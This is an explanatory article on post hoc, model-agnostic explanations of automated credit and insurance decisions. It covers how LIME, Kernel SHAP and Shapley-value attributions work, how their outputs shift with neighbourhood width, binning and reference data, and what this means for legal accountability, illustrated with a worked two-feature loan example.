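# Local, model-agnostic explanations of automated decisions and their use in legal accountability

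## What is a local explanation of an automated decision?

A local explanation is an account of why a computer model produced a particular output in a particular case, such as why it rejected a loan application or set a certain insurance premium, rather than of how the model works in general. Local explanations became a distinct research field in the 2010s, as firms adopted models too complicated for anyone to read. The best-known methods test the model without examining its internal workings. They feed it altered versions of the case, record the outputs, and describe the pattern in a form that a person can follow, such as a short weighted list of factors, a rule, or a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change.

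Such methods are now common in finance. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 81% of those using AI also used some explanation method. The two most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks the factors a model relies on overall, and SHAP (64%), which gives each factor a numerical share in an output.

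The system to be explained is a decision model, which is trained to turn data about a person into a score or a decision. Mathematically, it is a function *f* that takes a list of facts *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). Each item on the list, such as income or debt, is called a feature, and the case whose outcome someone wants to understand is called the query. An algorithm, rather than a person, produced the function by fitting it to records of past cases, such as which earlier borrowers repaid.

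Suppose a lender has a very small decision model with two features, both in thousands of euros. It approves an applicant who meets either of these conditions:

- income is at least 40;
- income is at least 25 and debt is at most 5.

An applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 8. The income is below 40, the debt is above 5, and the model rejects the application.

Anyone who can see the rule can explain this refusal completely, but real models offer no such rule. Examiners from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found car-loan scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). The most common type of model in the British survey, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Printing out such a model in full would not help an applicant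 understand its decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that even with the simplest kind of model, if hundreds of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

### Local, post hoc, model-agnostic

The available methods differ along three distinctions, the first of which is between global and local explanations. In the lender example, debt matters for the applicant who earns 30, since reducing it from 8 to 5 would turn the refusal into an approval. It is irrelevant for someone earning 50, whom the model approves whatever they owe, and for someone earning 20, whom it refuses even if they owe nothing. A global explanation has to cover all of these people, while a local one covers only the query and cases close to it. So "at your income, a debt above 5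 means refusal" is a good local explanation but a poor guide to the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that are important across the whole model may be unimportant near a given case, and vice versa.

Global and local explanations tend to have different audiences. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) assign global explanations mainly to model developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers who want to know about, say, a credit decision. This division is probably too simple for legal disputes, because a judge hearing one applicant's complaint may well need to know whether the lender treats other people the same way.

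The second distinction is between models that people can understand directly and models that need an explanation added afterwards. A reader can follow a small decision tree from question to question until it reaches an answer. A generalised additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature, can also be inspected directly. The example lender's rule belongs in this family. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model without changing it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) recommends that regulators treat the explanation system and the AI system as distinct. One can then compare the two case by case and find where the explanation fails to match the model. This comparison doesn't apply to a model that people can understand directly, because the model is its own explanation.

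Lastly, post hoc methods differ in the access to the model they require. Some use a neural network's internal weights or activations. A model-agnostic method requires only submitting inputs and reading outputs, so it works on any kind of model. With the example lender, this would mean sending in applications with slightly different incomes and debts and noting which ones it approves.

The related terms have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how far a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how far a person can get an account of its output. They note that the US standards agency NIST uses the terms roughly the other way round.

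### What the parties want from an explanation

In legal debate, explanations are mostly a means to accountability, a word people use for nearly everything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. Accountability in this sense is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

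For an automated loan refusal, the actor who must justify the decision is the lender, which chose to use the model, rather than the model itself. The forum could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Transparency is similarly not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

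Under this definition, a letter explaining a refusal is at most one component of accountability. If the applicant has nowhere to take the letter, the lender has not answered to anyone. The definition also requires the lender to justify its decision. "Your debt was above 5" explains the refusal, but the lender must still show why 5 is a sensible limit and why it did not choose 10, which probing the model cannot reveal.

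*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims of an explanation for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result. Regulators and courts add a fourth aim, finding evidence of unlawful treatment. The same explanation can serve one of these aims well and be useless for another.

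Doshi-Velez and colleagues reviewed the explanations that US law requires from human decision makers. They found that these explanations usually answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently. For the refused applicant, the main factors are an income below 40 and a debt above 5.

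Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Here the applicant could reduce the debt by 3 or increase their income by 10. This advice is valid only while the lender uses the same model. A true explanation does not always show the applicant how to get a better decision. For example, if the lender had refused the applicant because of their age, knowing the reason would not help them change the outcome.

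A person who contests a refusal claims that it was wrong and should be reversed, rather than accepting it and planning around it, as someone seeking recourse does. Suppose the lender's file shows a debt of 8 when the applicant owes 4. An explanation that names debt points the applicant to the entry to check, a use that Wachter and colleagues describe as a guided audit of the data. If the debt really is 8, the same explanation gives the applicant no grounds to dispute the facts.

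Evidence of unlawful treatment matters to many people besides the applicant. To find out whether race improperly influenced a loan decision, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest resubmitting the application with only the race changed and seeing whether the outcome changes. This test can't be run on the many models that, like the example lender's, don't take race as an input, even though other features may act as proxies for it. Wachter and colleagues, who otherwise favor individual explanations, think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better for uncovering systematic bias.

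The law does not require every decision maker to give reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a US judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. When a badly designed product injures someone, the maker is liable whatever its reasons for the design. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society generally expects an explanation under three conditions: the decision affected someone other than the decision maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. A loan refusal easily meets the first two. The third is harder to apply to automated decisions, because applicants facing a model they cannot interpret may have no reason to suspect an error until they see an explanation.

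### From copying whole networks to explaining single cases

The practice of explaining one model with another predates the current debate. In the 1990s, neural networks often predicted better than decision trees, but their users could not tell what the networks had learned. Craven (1996), a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, treated extracting a readable model from a trained network as a learning problem. A second, simpler model, or surrogate, learns to imitate the network rather than to predict real-world outcomes.

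Craven and Shavlik described the resulting algorithm, TREPAN, the same year in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN first has the network label its own training examples. It then grows a decision tree to reproduce those labels, adding one question at a time. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree, where few examples are left, but TREPAN can generate new cases and have the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. To keep the tree readable, Craven and Shavlik limited it to 15 questions.

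They measured success by fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right about the world, was the wrong measure because a surrogate should copy the network's mistakes too. Over four tasks, with between 13 and 64 features each, fidelity ranged from 85.7% (recognising a type of DNA sequence) to 95.9% (congressional voting records).

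These figures are good for someone who wants a general idea of what a network has learned, but less useful for an individual who wants to understand one decision. At 85.7% agreement, the tree contradicts the network in about one case in seven, and a person in one of those cases would receive an explanation of a decision the network never made. A larger tree might agree more often, but fewer people could read it.

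TREPAN was already model-agnostic. Craven and Shavlik observed that it used the network purely as a black box and could just as well be applied to other opaque systems. Later methods narrowed the explanation to a single case. In 2010 David Baehrens and colleagues published a method for explaining individual classifications, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko separately published another that drew on game theory. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple model, typically a weighted list of a few features, to the decision model's outputs on altered copies of the query, giving the closest copies the most weight. This simple model is a local surrogate, and the weighted set of altered copies it is fitted to is its neighbourhood.

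In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that global surrogates of complex models usually end up either unreadable or too simple to represent the original. Approximating the model near a single case may be more manageable. For example, one can explain why a model classes the sentence "This is not bad" as positive without explaining everything the model does with language. A local surrogate covers only cases close to the one being explained, which keeps it short and may also let it match the model's behavior there.

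Model-agnostic explanations appealed to firms largely for practical reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if an explanation doesn't depend on a model's inner workings, developers can use whatever model predicts best, replace it later without teaching users a new style of explanation, and compare two rival models on the same terms. Outsourcing has since given firms another reason to use these methods. A third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey came from outside suppliers, and 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said that they only partly understood their AI technology, largely because of bought-in models. Suppliers may be unwilling to disclose how a proprietary model works, but a method that needs only the model's outputs can still be run on it.

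Lawyers and regulators came to local explanations through the legal practice of giving reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) observes that this practice is common in both making and applying law, which helps explain why regulators turned to explanations as a protection against AI harms. Model-agnostic methods seemed to offer an easy way to extend it to machines. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law has never required people to describe the signals passing through their neurons and need not require the equivalent from a computer. In their view, a legal explanation should show how certain factors affected the outcome, which a lender can do without exposing trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues add that a duty to convey a model's internal logic to lay people could rule out many standard machine learning techniques. Some supervisors have since referred to specific tools.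 A 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers' use of complex AI could be made conditional on tools such as LIME or Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantity behind SHAP, provided that everyone recognises their limits.

Much of this appeal is to the lender, who keeps the model closed and usually also runs the method that explains it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, warned that in some domains the law or ethics may require exact explanations, and that a black-box model may be unacceptable or even illegal there.

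## How does LIME build its model of the model?

LIME explains one output by solving a regression problem. Its local surrogate is usually a short linear formula whose coefficients are the explanation. More than 21,000 papers had cited the method by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its many variants.

### The procedure and its objective

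LIME needs a decision model that returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will repay. For a model that only answers yes or no, 1 can stand for approval and 0 for refusal. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe has six steps:

1. Translate the query into components that a person can read, such as the words of a text. Each component is a switch, with 1 meaning "as in the query" and 0 meaning "changed or removed". The query itself is a row of ones.
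2. Create altered cases by setting randomly chosen switches to 0.
3. Convert each altered case back into the form that the decision model accepts, run the model and record its output.
4. Give each altered case a weight, which is larger the closer the case is to the query.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from a small number of the switches.
6. Report the coefficients. A positive one means that the component, as it stands in the query, raises the output.

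The translation in step 1 matters because many models work on inputs that nobody can read. A text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, but LIME can still explain the classifier's output in terms of the words themselves.

Written as mathematics, the fitted formula solves this problem:

explanation(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

- *x* is the query and *f* is the decision model.
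- *G* is the family of simple models that the user allows, such as all linear formulas, and *g* is one member of it.
- *π*ₓ(*z*) is the weight of an altered case *z*. LIME sets it to exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²), where *D* is a distance and *σ* is the width of the neighbourhood. A case identical to the query has weight 1, a case at distance *σ* has weight 0.37, and a case twice as far away has weight 0.02.
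- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly *g* imitates *f*. It is the sum, over all altered cases, of *π*ₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *z*′ is the row of switches that belongs to *z*.
- *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear formula or the depth of a decision tree.

In theory LIME balances loss against complexity, but in practice the user picks a maximum number of components, *K*, and the complexity penalty is zero up to *K* and infinite beyond it. Searching every possible set of *K* components would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks unhelpful coefficients to zero, and then refits the formula with only those components. The user therefore sets the maximum number of reasons an explanation can contain before LIME analyzes the case.

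LIME spends most of its computing time running the decision model thousands of times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one output of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered cases. Explaining a model's output for an image took about ten minutes.

### Four versions of one loan application

The example lender requires an income of at least 40, or an income of at least 25 and a debt of at most 5. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 8, so the output is 0.

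The smallest useful neighbourhood has four equally weighted points: the application itself, a copy with a different income, a copy with a different debt, and a copy with both changed. The new debt is 4. The income rises modestly to 35 in one version of the example and further, to 42, in another.

| Change to the application | Output if the new income is 35 | Output if the new income is 42 |
|---|---|---|
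| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Debt only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Let *u* be 1 when the income has changed and *v* be 1 when the debt has changed. LIME codes these variables the other way round, which flips the signs of the slopes but not their sizes. With an income of 35, the best linear formula is *g* = 0 + 0*u* + 1*v*. Its slope is 0 for income and 1 for debt, and it matches the decision model on all four cases. According to this explanation, debt is the whole reason for the refusal.

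With an income of 42, least squares gives *g* = 0.25 + 0.5*u* + 0.5*v*, so income and debt now have equal weight. The formula is off by 0.25 in all four cases. It predicts 0.25 for the applicant, whose true output is 0. For the application with both changes it predicts 1.25, which isn't a possible output.

The two calculations use the same decision model, applicant and fitting method. Only the width of the neighbourhood differs, and that changed the stated reason. Both explanations are accurate for the cases tried, but the applicant would probably act on them differently, since the first doesn't show that earning 42 would be enough.

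Weighting cases by closeness doesn't remove income from the explanation here. Suppose each change halves a case's weight, so that the four cases in the right-hand column count 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The two slopes rise to ⅔ each and the prediction for the applicant falls to 1/9. As the weights of the altered cases shrink further, the surrogate becomes more accurate for the applicant, but both slopes approach 1, because either change on its own produces an approval. Whether income appears at all depends on how far the altered incomes are from the applicant's.

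### How tables, text and images differ

Loan applications are tables, the type of data that needs the most preparation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default implementation in detail. LIME divides the range of each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. The switch for a feature is 1 if an altered case falls into the same bin as the query. To create an altered case, LIME picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. Because it does this separately for each feature, the altered cases won't reflect the pattern if high incomes and large debts usually go together in the data. The explanation may then rest partly on how the decision model treats combinations of income and debt that few real applicants have.

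For tables, the default distance counts the features whose values fall outside the query's bins. An income just outside the query's bin is therefore as distant as an enormous one. If 35 and 42 fell into the same neighbouring bin, they would get the same weight at any kernel width.

Binning also means that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation for any two queries that share all their bins, as Garreau and von Luxburg prove. Suppose one of the lender's income bins runs from 35 to 50, and two applicants each owe 8. The model refuses a loan to the one who earns 38 and approves a loan for the one who earns 41. LIME would attach the same coefficients to both decisions. Narrower bins reduce the problem. Users can also switch binning off, but then they lose the readable ranges it was meant to supply.

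Text is easier, since the components are the distinct words of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME randomly chooses how many of these words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each. LIME weights each altered text based only on the share of the document's distinct words it has deleted, so deleting "not" has the same effect on the weight as deleting "the".

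Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* works through an example of a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. In the variants shown, which have some words deleted, the probability stays at 99% whenever "channel!" is present and falls to 17% whenever it is missing, so LIME gives that word a large positive weight and the others zero. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", every weight is zero because no deletion changes the result, so a LIME explanation can be empty even though the model had some basis for its output.

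For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and blanks some of them out. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), each patch has an even chance by default of being replaced with its average colour, so a typical altered image loses about half of its patches. Under the default weights, such an image still counts about half as much as the original, so LIME treats even heavily altered images as fairly close to it.

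Most image classifiers cannot handle a missing patch, so LIME has to fill it with a colour, and the choice of colour also affects the classifier's predictions and therefore the explanation. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a photograph of a husky for which the classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a 77% probability when average colours filled the gaps. Filling the same gaps with black changed the prediction drastically. The choice of bin edges for a table biases an explanation in a similar way.

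The components cannot explain some of a model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

### What the original experiments tested

Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated LIME in 2016, first with simulated users and then with people. The simulations used models that classified 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative. To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

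In the next simulation, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed, and a simulated user had to identify such predictions from the explanations alone. LIME beat the three alternatives for all the models and both sets of reviews. The researchers then tested whether explanations could help a user choose between two models. They added ten artificial features that were linked to the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user who counted the predictions that relied on the artificial features picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the one-word-at-a-time method.

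In the best-known text experiment, a classifier was 94% accurate at sorting messages from online newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these accidental clues was less accurate on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

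Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of these two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations of six messages, with six words per explanation, and 100 workers took part for each combination of explanation method and message-selection method. Most picked the right classifier, and they did so more often with LIME than with the rival method, and more often when an algorithm chose a varied set of messages than when the messages were random.

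Other workers then tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people began, five more worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a last round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Each path through the three rounds took about 11 minutes of worker time, and average accuracy on the web pages rose.

For the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

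These results are good evidence that LIME can help people find faults in a model. The husky result is probably the weakest, since the same students answered the same questions twice with no comparison group, and some may have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The results are weaker evidence for LIME's legal use. All the experiments used text or images rather than tables of personal data. The participants were judging models that someone could discard or retrain, which a refused applicant can't do, and none of them had to rely on a single explanation of a decision about themselves.

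### When the coefficients track the model

If LIME works, it should at least work on models simple enough for the right answer to be obvious. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, took a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, and calculated what LIME's coefficients settle at as the number of altered cases grows. They simplified the method a little, drawing the cases from a bell curve and weighting them by ordinary straight-line distance. With some rearrangement, their result for feature *j* is:

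coefficient = *a*ⱼ × (average of feature *j* inside the query's bin − its average outside the bin)

Both averages give more weight to cases near the query. The number *a*ⱼ is the model's gradient for feature *j*, or how much the output rises when the feature rises by one unit. LIME's coefficients are therefore proportional to the gradient, and a feature the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero.

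Garreau and von Luxburg checked the formula on a model with ten features that used only two, *f*(*x*) = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂. With a width of 1 and 10,000 altered cases per run, the coefficients were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. LIME identified the right features and signs, but one coefficient was almost three times the size of the other, even though the model weights the two features equally. They advise against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank the main reasons for a decision.

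They then changed the width from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature vanished from the explanation. The width determines where the weighted cases centre, between the average of the data and the query. If that point is the middle of the query's bin, the cases above and below the bin balance out, so the average outside equals the average inside. The bracket in the formula is then zero, and so is the coefficient, however strongly the model depends on the feature. The first feature still had a clear coefficient at 0.53, so that width was not absurdly small.

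Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up paper covers the default implementation, where distance depends on bins. In this implementation, the width does not affect the coefficients of a linear model, but the number of bins does. When they went from four bins to five, for data spread evenly from −10 to 10 and a query near the centre, all ten coefficients fell to almost zero. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, some coefficients changed sign as the width varied. Mardaoui and Garreau also found a sign change with text, where the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

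Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which avoid the region where coefficients shrink to zero or change sign, and they consider the default width for tabular data satisfactory. But at a very large width, every altered case has almost the same weight. The coefficient then compares the average output when a feature stays in the query's bin with the average output overall, while all the other features vary freely, so the explanation is much less local.

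The link to the gradient is also weaker for credit models than it sounds. The example lender's model has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since lowering the debt from 8 to 7.9 changes nothing. The same is true of gradient boosting with ordinary decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps. Any non-zero coefficient must therefore come from altered cases that cross a step. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for tree-like models, LIME produces artefacts that can mislead.

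### Choosing the neighbourhood

LIME's default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar points out that nobody seems to know where the 0.75 comes from, and calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem. He advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. That is reasonable for an analyst exploring a model, but less reassuring when a lender has to explain a refusal to an applicant, because the lender may accept whichever explanation matches what it expected.

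Researchers use very different settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) sets the width to 0.1 and uses 200 altered cases instead of the default 5,000. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that the default width, which exceeds 1 with two or more features, isn't truly local. But in a very narrow neighbourhood, most altered cases carry almost no weight, and repeated runs may produce different explanations.

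Shrinking the width may not be enough. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that LIME tends to describe the overall border between the two outcomes instead of the stretch near the query. LIME draws its cases from the whole range of the data and only afterwards gives the distant ones less weight, so features that matter everywhere can mask a feature that matters nearby. Their alternative searches outwards from the query until it finds a case with the other outcome, then samples around that case. They scored each surrogate by how well it matched the decision model in a small sphere around the query, with 1 as a perfect score. On one credit data set, default LIME scored 0.67, LIME with a tuned width 0.70, and their method 0.85. Across the four public data sets, tuning the width changed the score by at most 0.03, while the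 new method raised it by at least 0.10.

Which approval is closest to the example applicant depends on how distance is scaled, and the decision model does not determine which scale is right. If a thousand euros of debt counts as the same distance as a thousand euros of income, the closest approval is at a debt of 5, which is 3 away, while the income threshold is 10 away. Sampling there would identify debt as the reason. Many methods instead measure each feature relative to its spread in the data. If incomes typically vary by 20 and debts by 2, the income threshold is half a typical variation away and the debt threshold is one and a half, so income becomes the nearer reason.

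Choosing the width that gives the most faithful surrogate does not solve the problem either. In the four-case calculation, only the narrow neighbourhood had perfect fidelity, and it achieved this by leaving out the incomes at which the model behaves differently. *AutoLIME and PWA LIME towards robust explanations of deep dynamical models* proposes tuning the width automatically to balance fidelity against robustness, but somebody must still decide on the balance. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that real applications have no known true local importance against which to check a width.

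It therefore seems best to treat the neighbourhood as part of the question. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) doesn't assume that there is a single right level of locality, and treats coverage, the range of cases to which a surrogate applies, as something to report and vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls locality a modelling assumption about which altered cases should stand in for nearby alternatives. An applicant could sensibly ask "Why was this application refused, compared with slightly higher earners?" or "Why was it refused, compared with applicants in general?" The answers can differ, so readers need to know which comparison an explanation makes.

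### LIME as a set of interchangeable parts

Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) object to the common use of "LIME" as a name for local surrogates in general, because LIME is one configuration among many. Their paper, *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"), divides any local surrogate explainer into three parts that a user can replace separately: the readable representation of the data, the method of sampling altered cases, and the generation of the explanation, which includes the weights, the selection of features and the type of surrogate.

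The division helps to locate faults. For tables, LIME picks bins first and then generates a precise value within each bin, which adds randomness. Sokol and colleagues note that one can instead sample precise values first and then assign them to bins. This isn't possible with text or images, but for tables it removes one source of variation with no obvious drawback, provided that the samples stay close to the query.

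It also shows how easily a change to one part can disrupt another. Sokol and colleagues criticise the comparison by Laugel and colleagues because it ran LIME with binning turned off. Binning helps make LIME local by focusing the explanation on the ranges that contain the query. The scores of 0.67 and 0.85 are therefore a reason for caution when using LIME without binning, but they don't measure the default version.

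The surrogate can be replaced too. Sokol and colleagues fitted a linear formula and a small decision tree around a point in an artificial data set with a curved border between two classes. The tree followed the border much more closely, and its branches could be read as conditions. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports that its non-linear version of LIME cut the average error by 64.8%.

The loan example shows where such a gain comes from. With the larger rise in income, the linear formula was wrong on all four cases because a sum of separate contributions can't express the rule that either change is enough. A tree with two questions fits every case in that neighbourhood exactly: approve if the income is 42, otherwise approve if the debt is 4, otherwise refuse. But it would not show how much each factor contributed, and a tree fitted to the narrower neighbourhood would still leave income out.

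## How do SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals describe the same decision?

SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, like LIME, describe a decision by testing altered versions of the case. SHAP divides the outcome among the features, an anchor is a rule under which the outcome almost always stays the same, and a counterfactual is a nearby case with a different outcome. For the refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8, the explanations can cite debt, income or both, and all of them can be correct.

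### The Shapley value

SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose Ann would earn a company 10 alone, Ben would earn it 20 alone, and they would earn it 50 together. Ann adds 10 if she starts and 30 if she joins Ben. Her Shapley value is the average of the two, 20, and Ben's is 30.

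With more players, one averages over every order in which they could join. The share of player *i* among *M* players is:

*φ*ᵢ = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

- *v*(*S*) is what the group *S* earns on its own, so the second bracket is what *i* adds to that group.
- |*S*| is the number of players in *S*, and the first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

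Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never contributes anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

To explain a decision model, we treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings, so *v*(*S*) is the output when the model is given only the features in *S*. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose values to fill in for the other features, and the axioms don't specify how. The number of groups doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

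### Kernel SHAP as a version of LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values to LIME. They considered every explanation that consists of a base value *φ*₀ plus one number per feature, a family that includes LIME's linear formula, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and the feature numbers to add up to the model's output for the query. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the query to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's number does not fall.

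LIME's usual settings don't guarantee them. In the earlier calculation with an income of 42, LIME's formula predicted 0.25 for an applicant whose output was 0, which violates local accuracy. But Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and gives each altered case this weight:

weight = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

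Here *k* is the number of features that keep the query's values, and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *M*. In this method, called Kernel SHAP, the weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *M*, so the formula must be exact both for the query and when every feature has changed.

On the same four cases, Kernel SHAP gives *g* = 0 + 0.5*u* + 0.5*v*. The slopes match LIME's, but unlike LIME's formula, this one is right for the original application and for the one with both changes. It is off by 0.5 on the two cases with only one change, where LIME was off by 0.25.

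The weights also make SHAP less local than LIME. LIME's weights fall as cases get further from the applicant's, but Kernel SHAP gives as much weight to a case that keeps only one of the applicant's values as to one that keeps all but one. With ten features, both have a weight of 0.1, while a case that keeps five values has a weight of 0.0014.

### One refusal, three reference applicants

The simplest way to fill a gap is to copy the missing value from another person, the reference. Merrick and Taly call this a single-reference game. The attributions then explain why the model treated the applicant differently from the reference. The table compares the example applicant with three people whom the lender's model approves.

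| Reference (income, debt) | Output with the applicant's income and the reference's debt | Output with the reference's income and the applicant's debt | Share of income | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 28, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 45, 9 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The calculation in the first row starts from the reference and replaces its income with the applicant's. The output stays at 1 because an income of 30 with a debt of 3 is good enough. Replacing the debt as well lowers the output to 0. In this order, income contributes 0 and debt contributes −1. Reversing the order swaps these contributions, so each averages −0.5.

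In every row, the shares add up to exactly −1, the full difference between an approval and a refusal. But income and debt are tied in the first row, while the principal reason is debt in the second and income in the third. The principal reason differs between rows because someone who earns 28 can only have qualified through a low debt, and someone who owes 9 can only have qualified through a high income.

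Software normally uses many references. Merrick and Taly prove that the result is the average of the single-reference results, so it depends on who is in the reference data. If eight of ten references were like the person in the second row, one were like the person in the first, and one were like the person in the third, debt would get −0.85 and income −0.15.

Averaging can also hide a reason. When the applicant is compared with someone the model refuses, who earns 20 and owes 2, income gets +0.5, because the applicant earns more, and debt gets −0.5. If the reference data consist of this person and the one who earns 45 and owes 3, the attribution to income averages zero and debt appears to be the only reason. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had the largest attribution in over 60% of the single comparisons,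 but its average attribution was close to zero.

Merrick and Taly examined a high-income borrower rejected by a model trained on data from the online lender Lending Club. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the risk, while the contributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio rounded to zero. Against accepted applicants only, these three added 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. Merrick and Taly think the second comparison is more apt for a rejected borrower because it leaves out other rejected applications.

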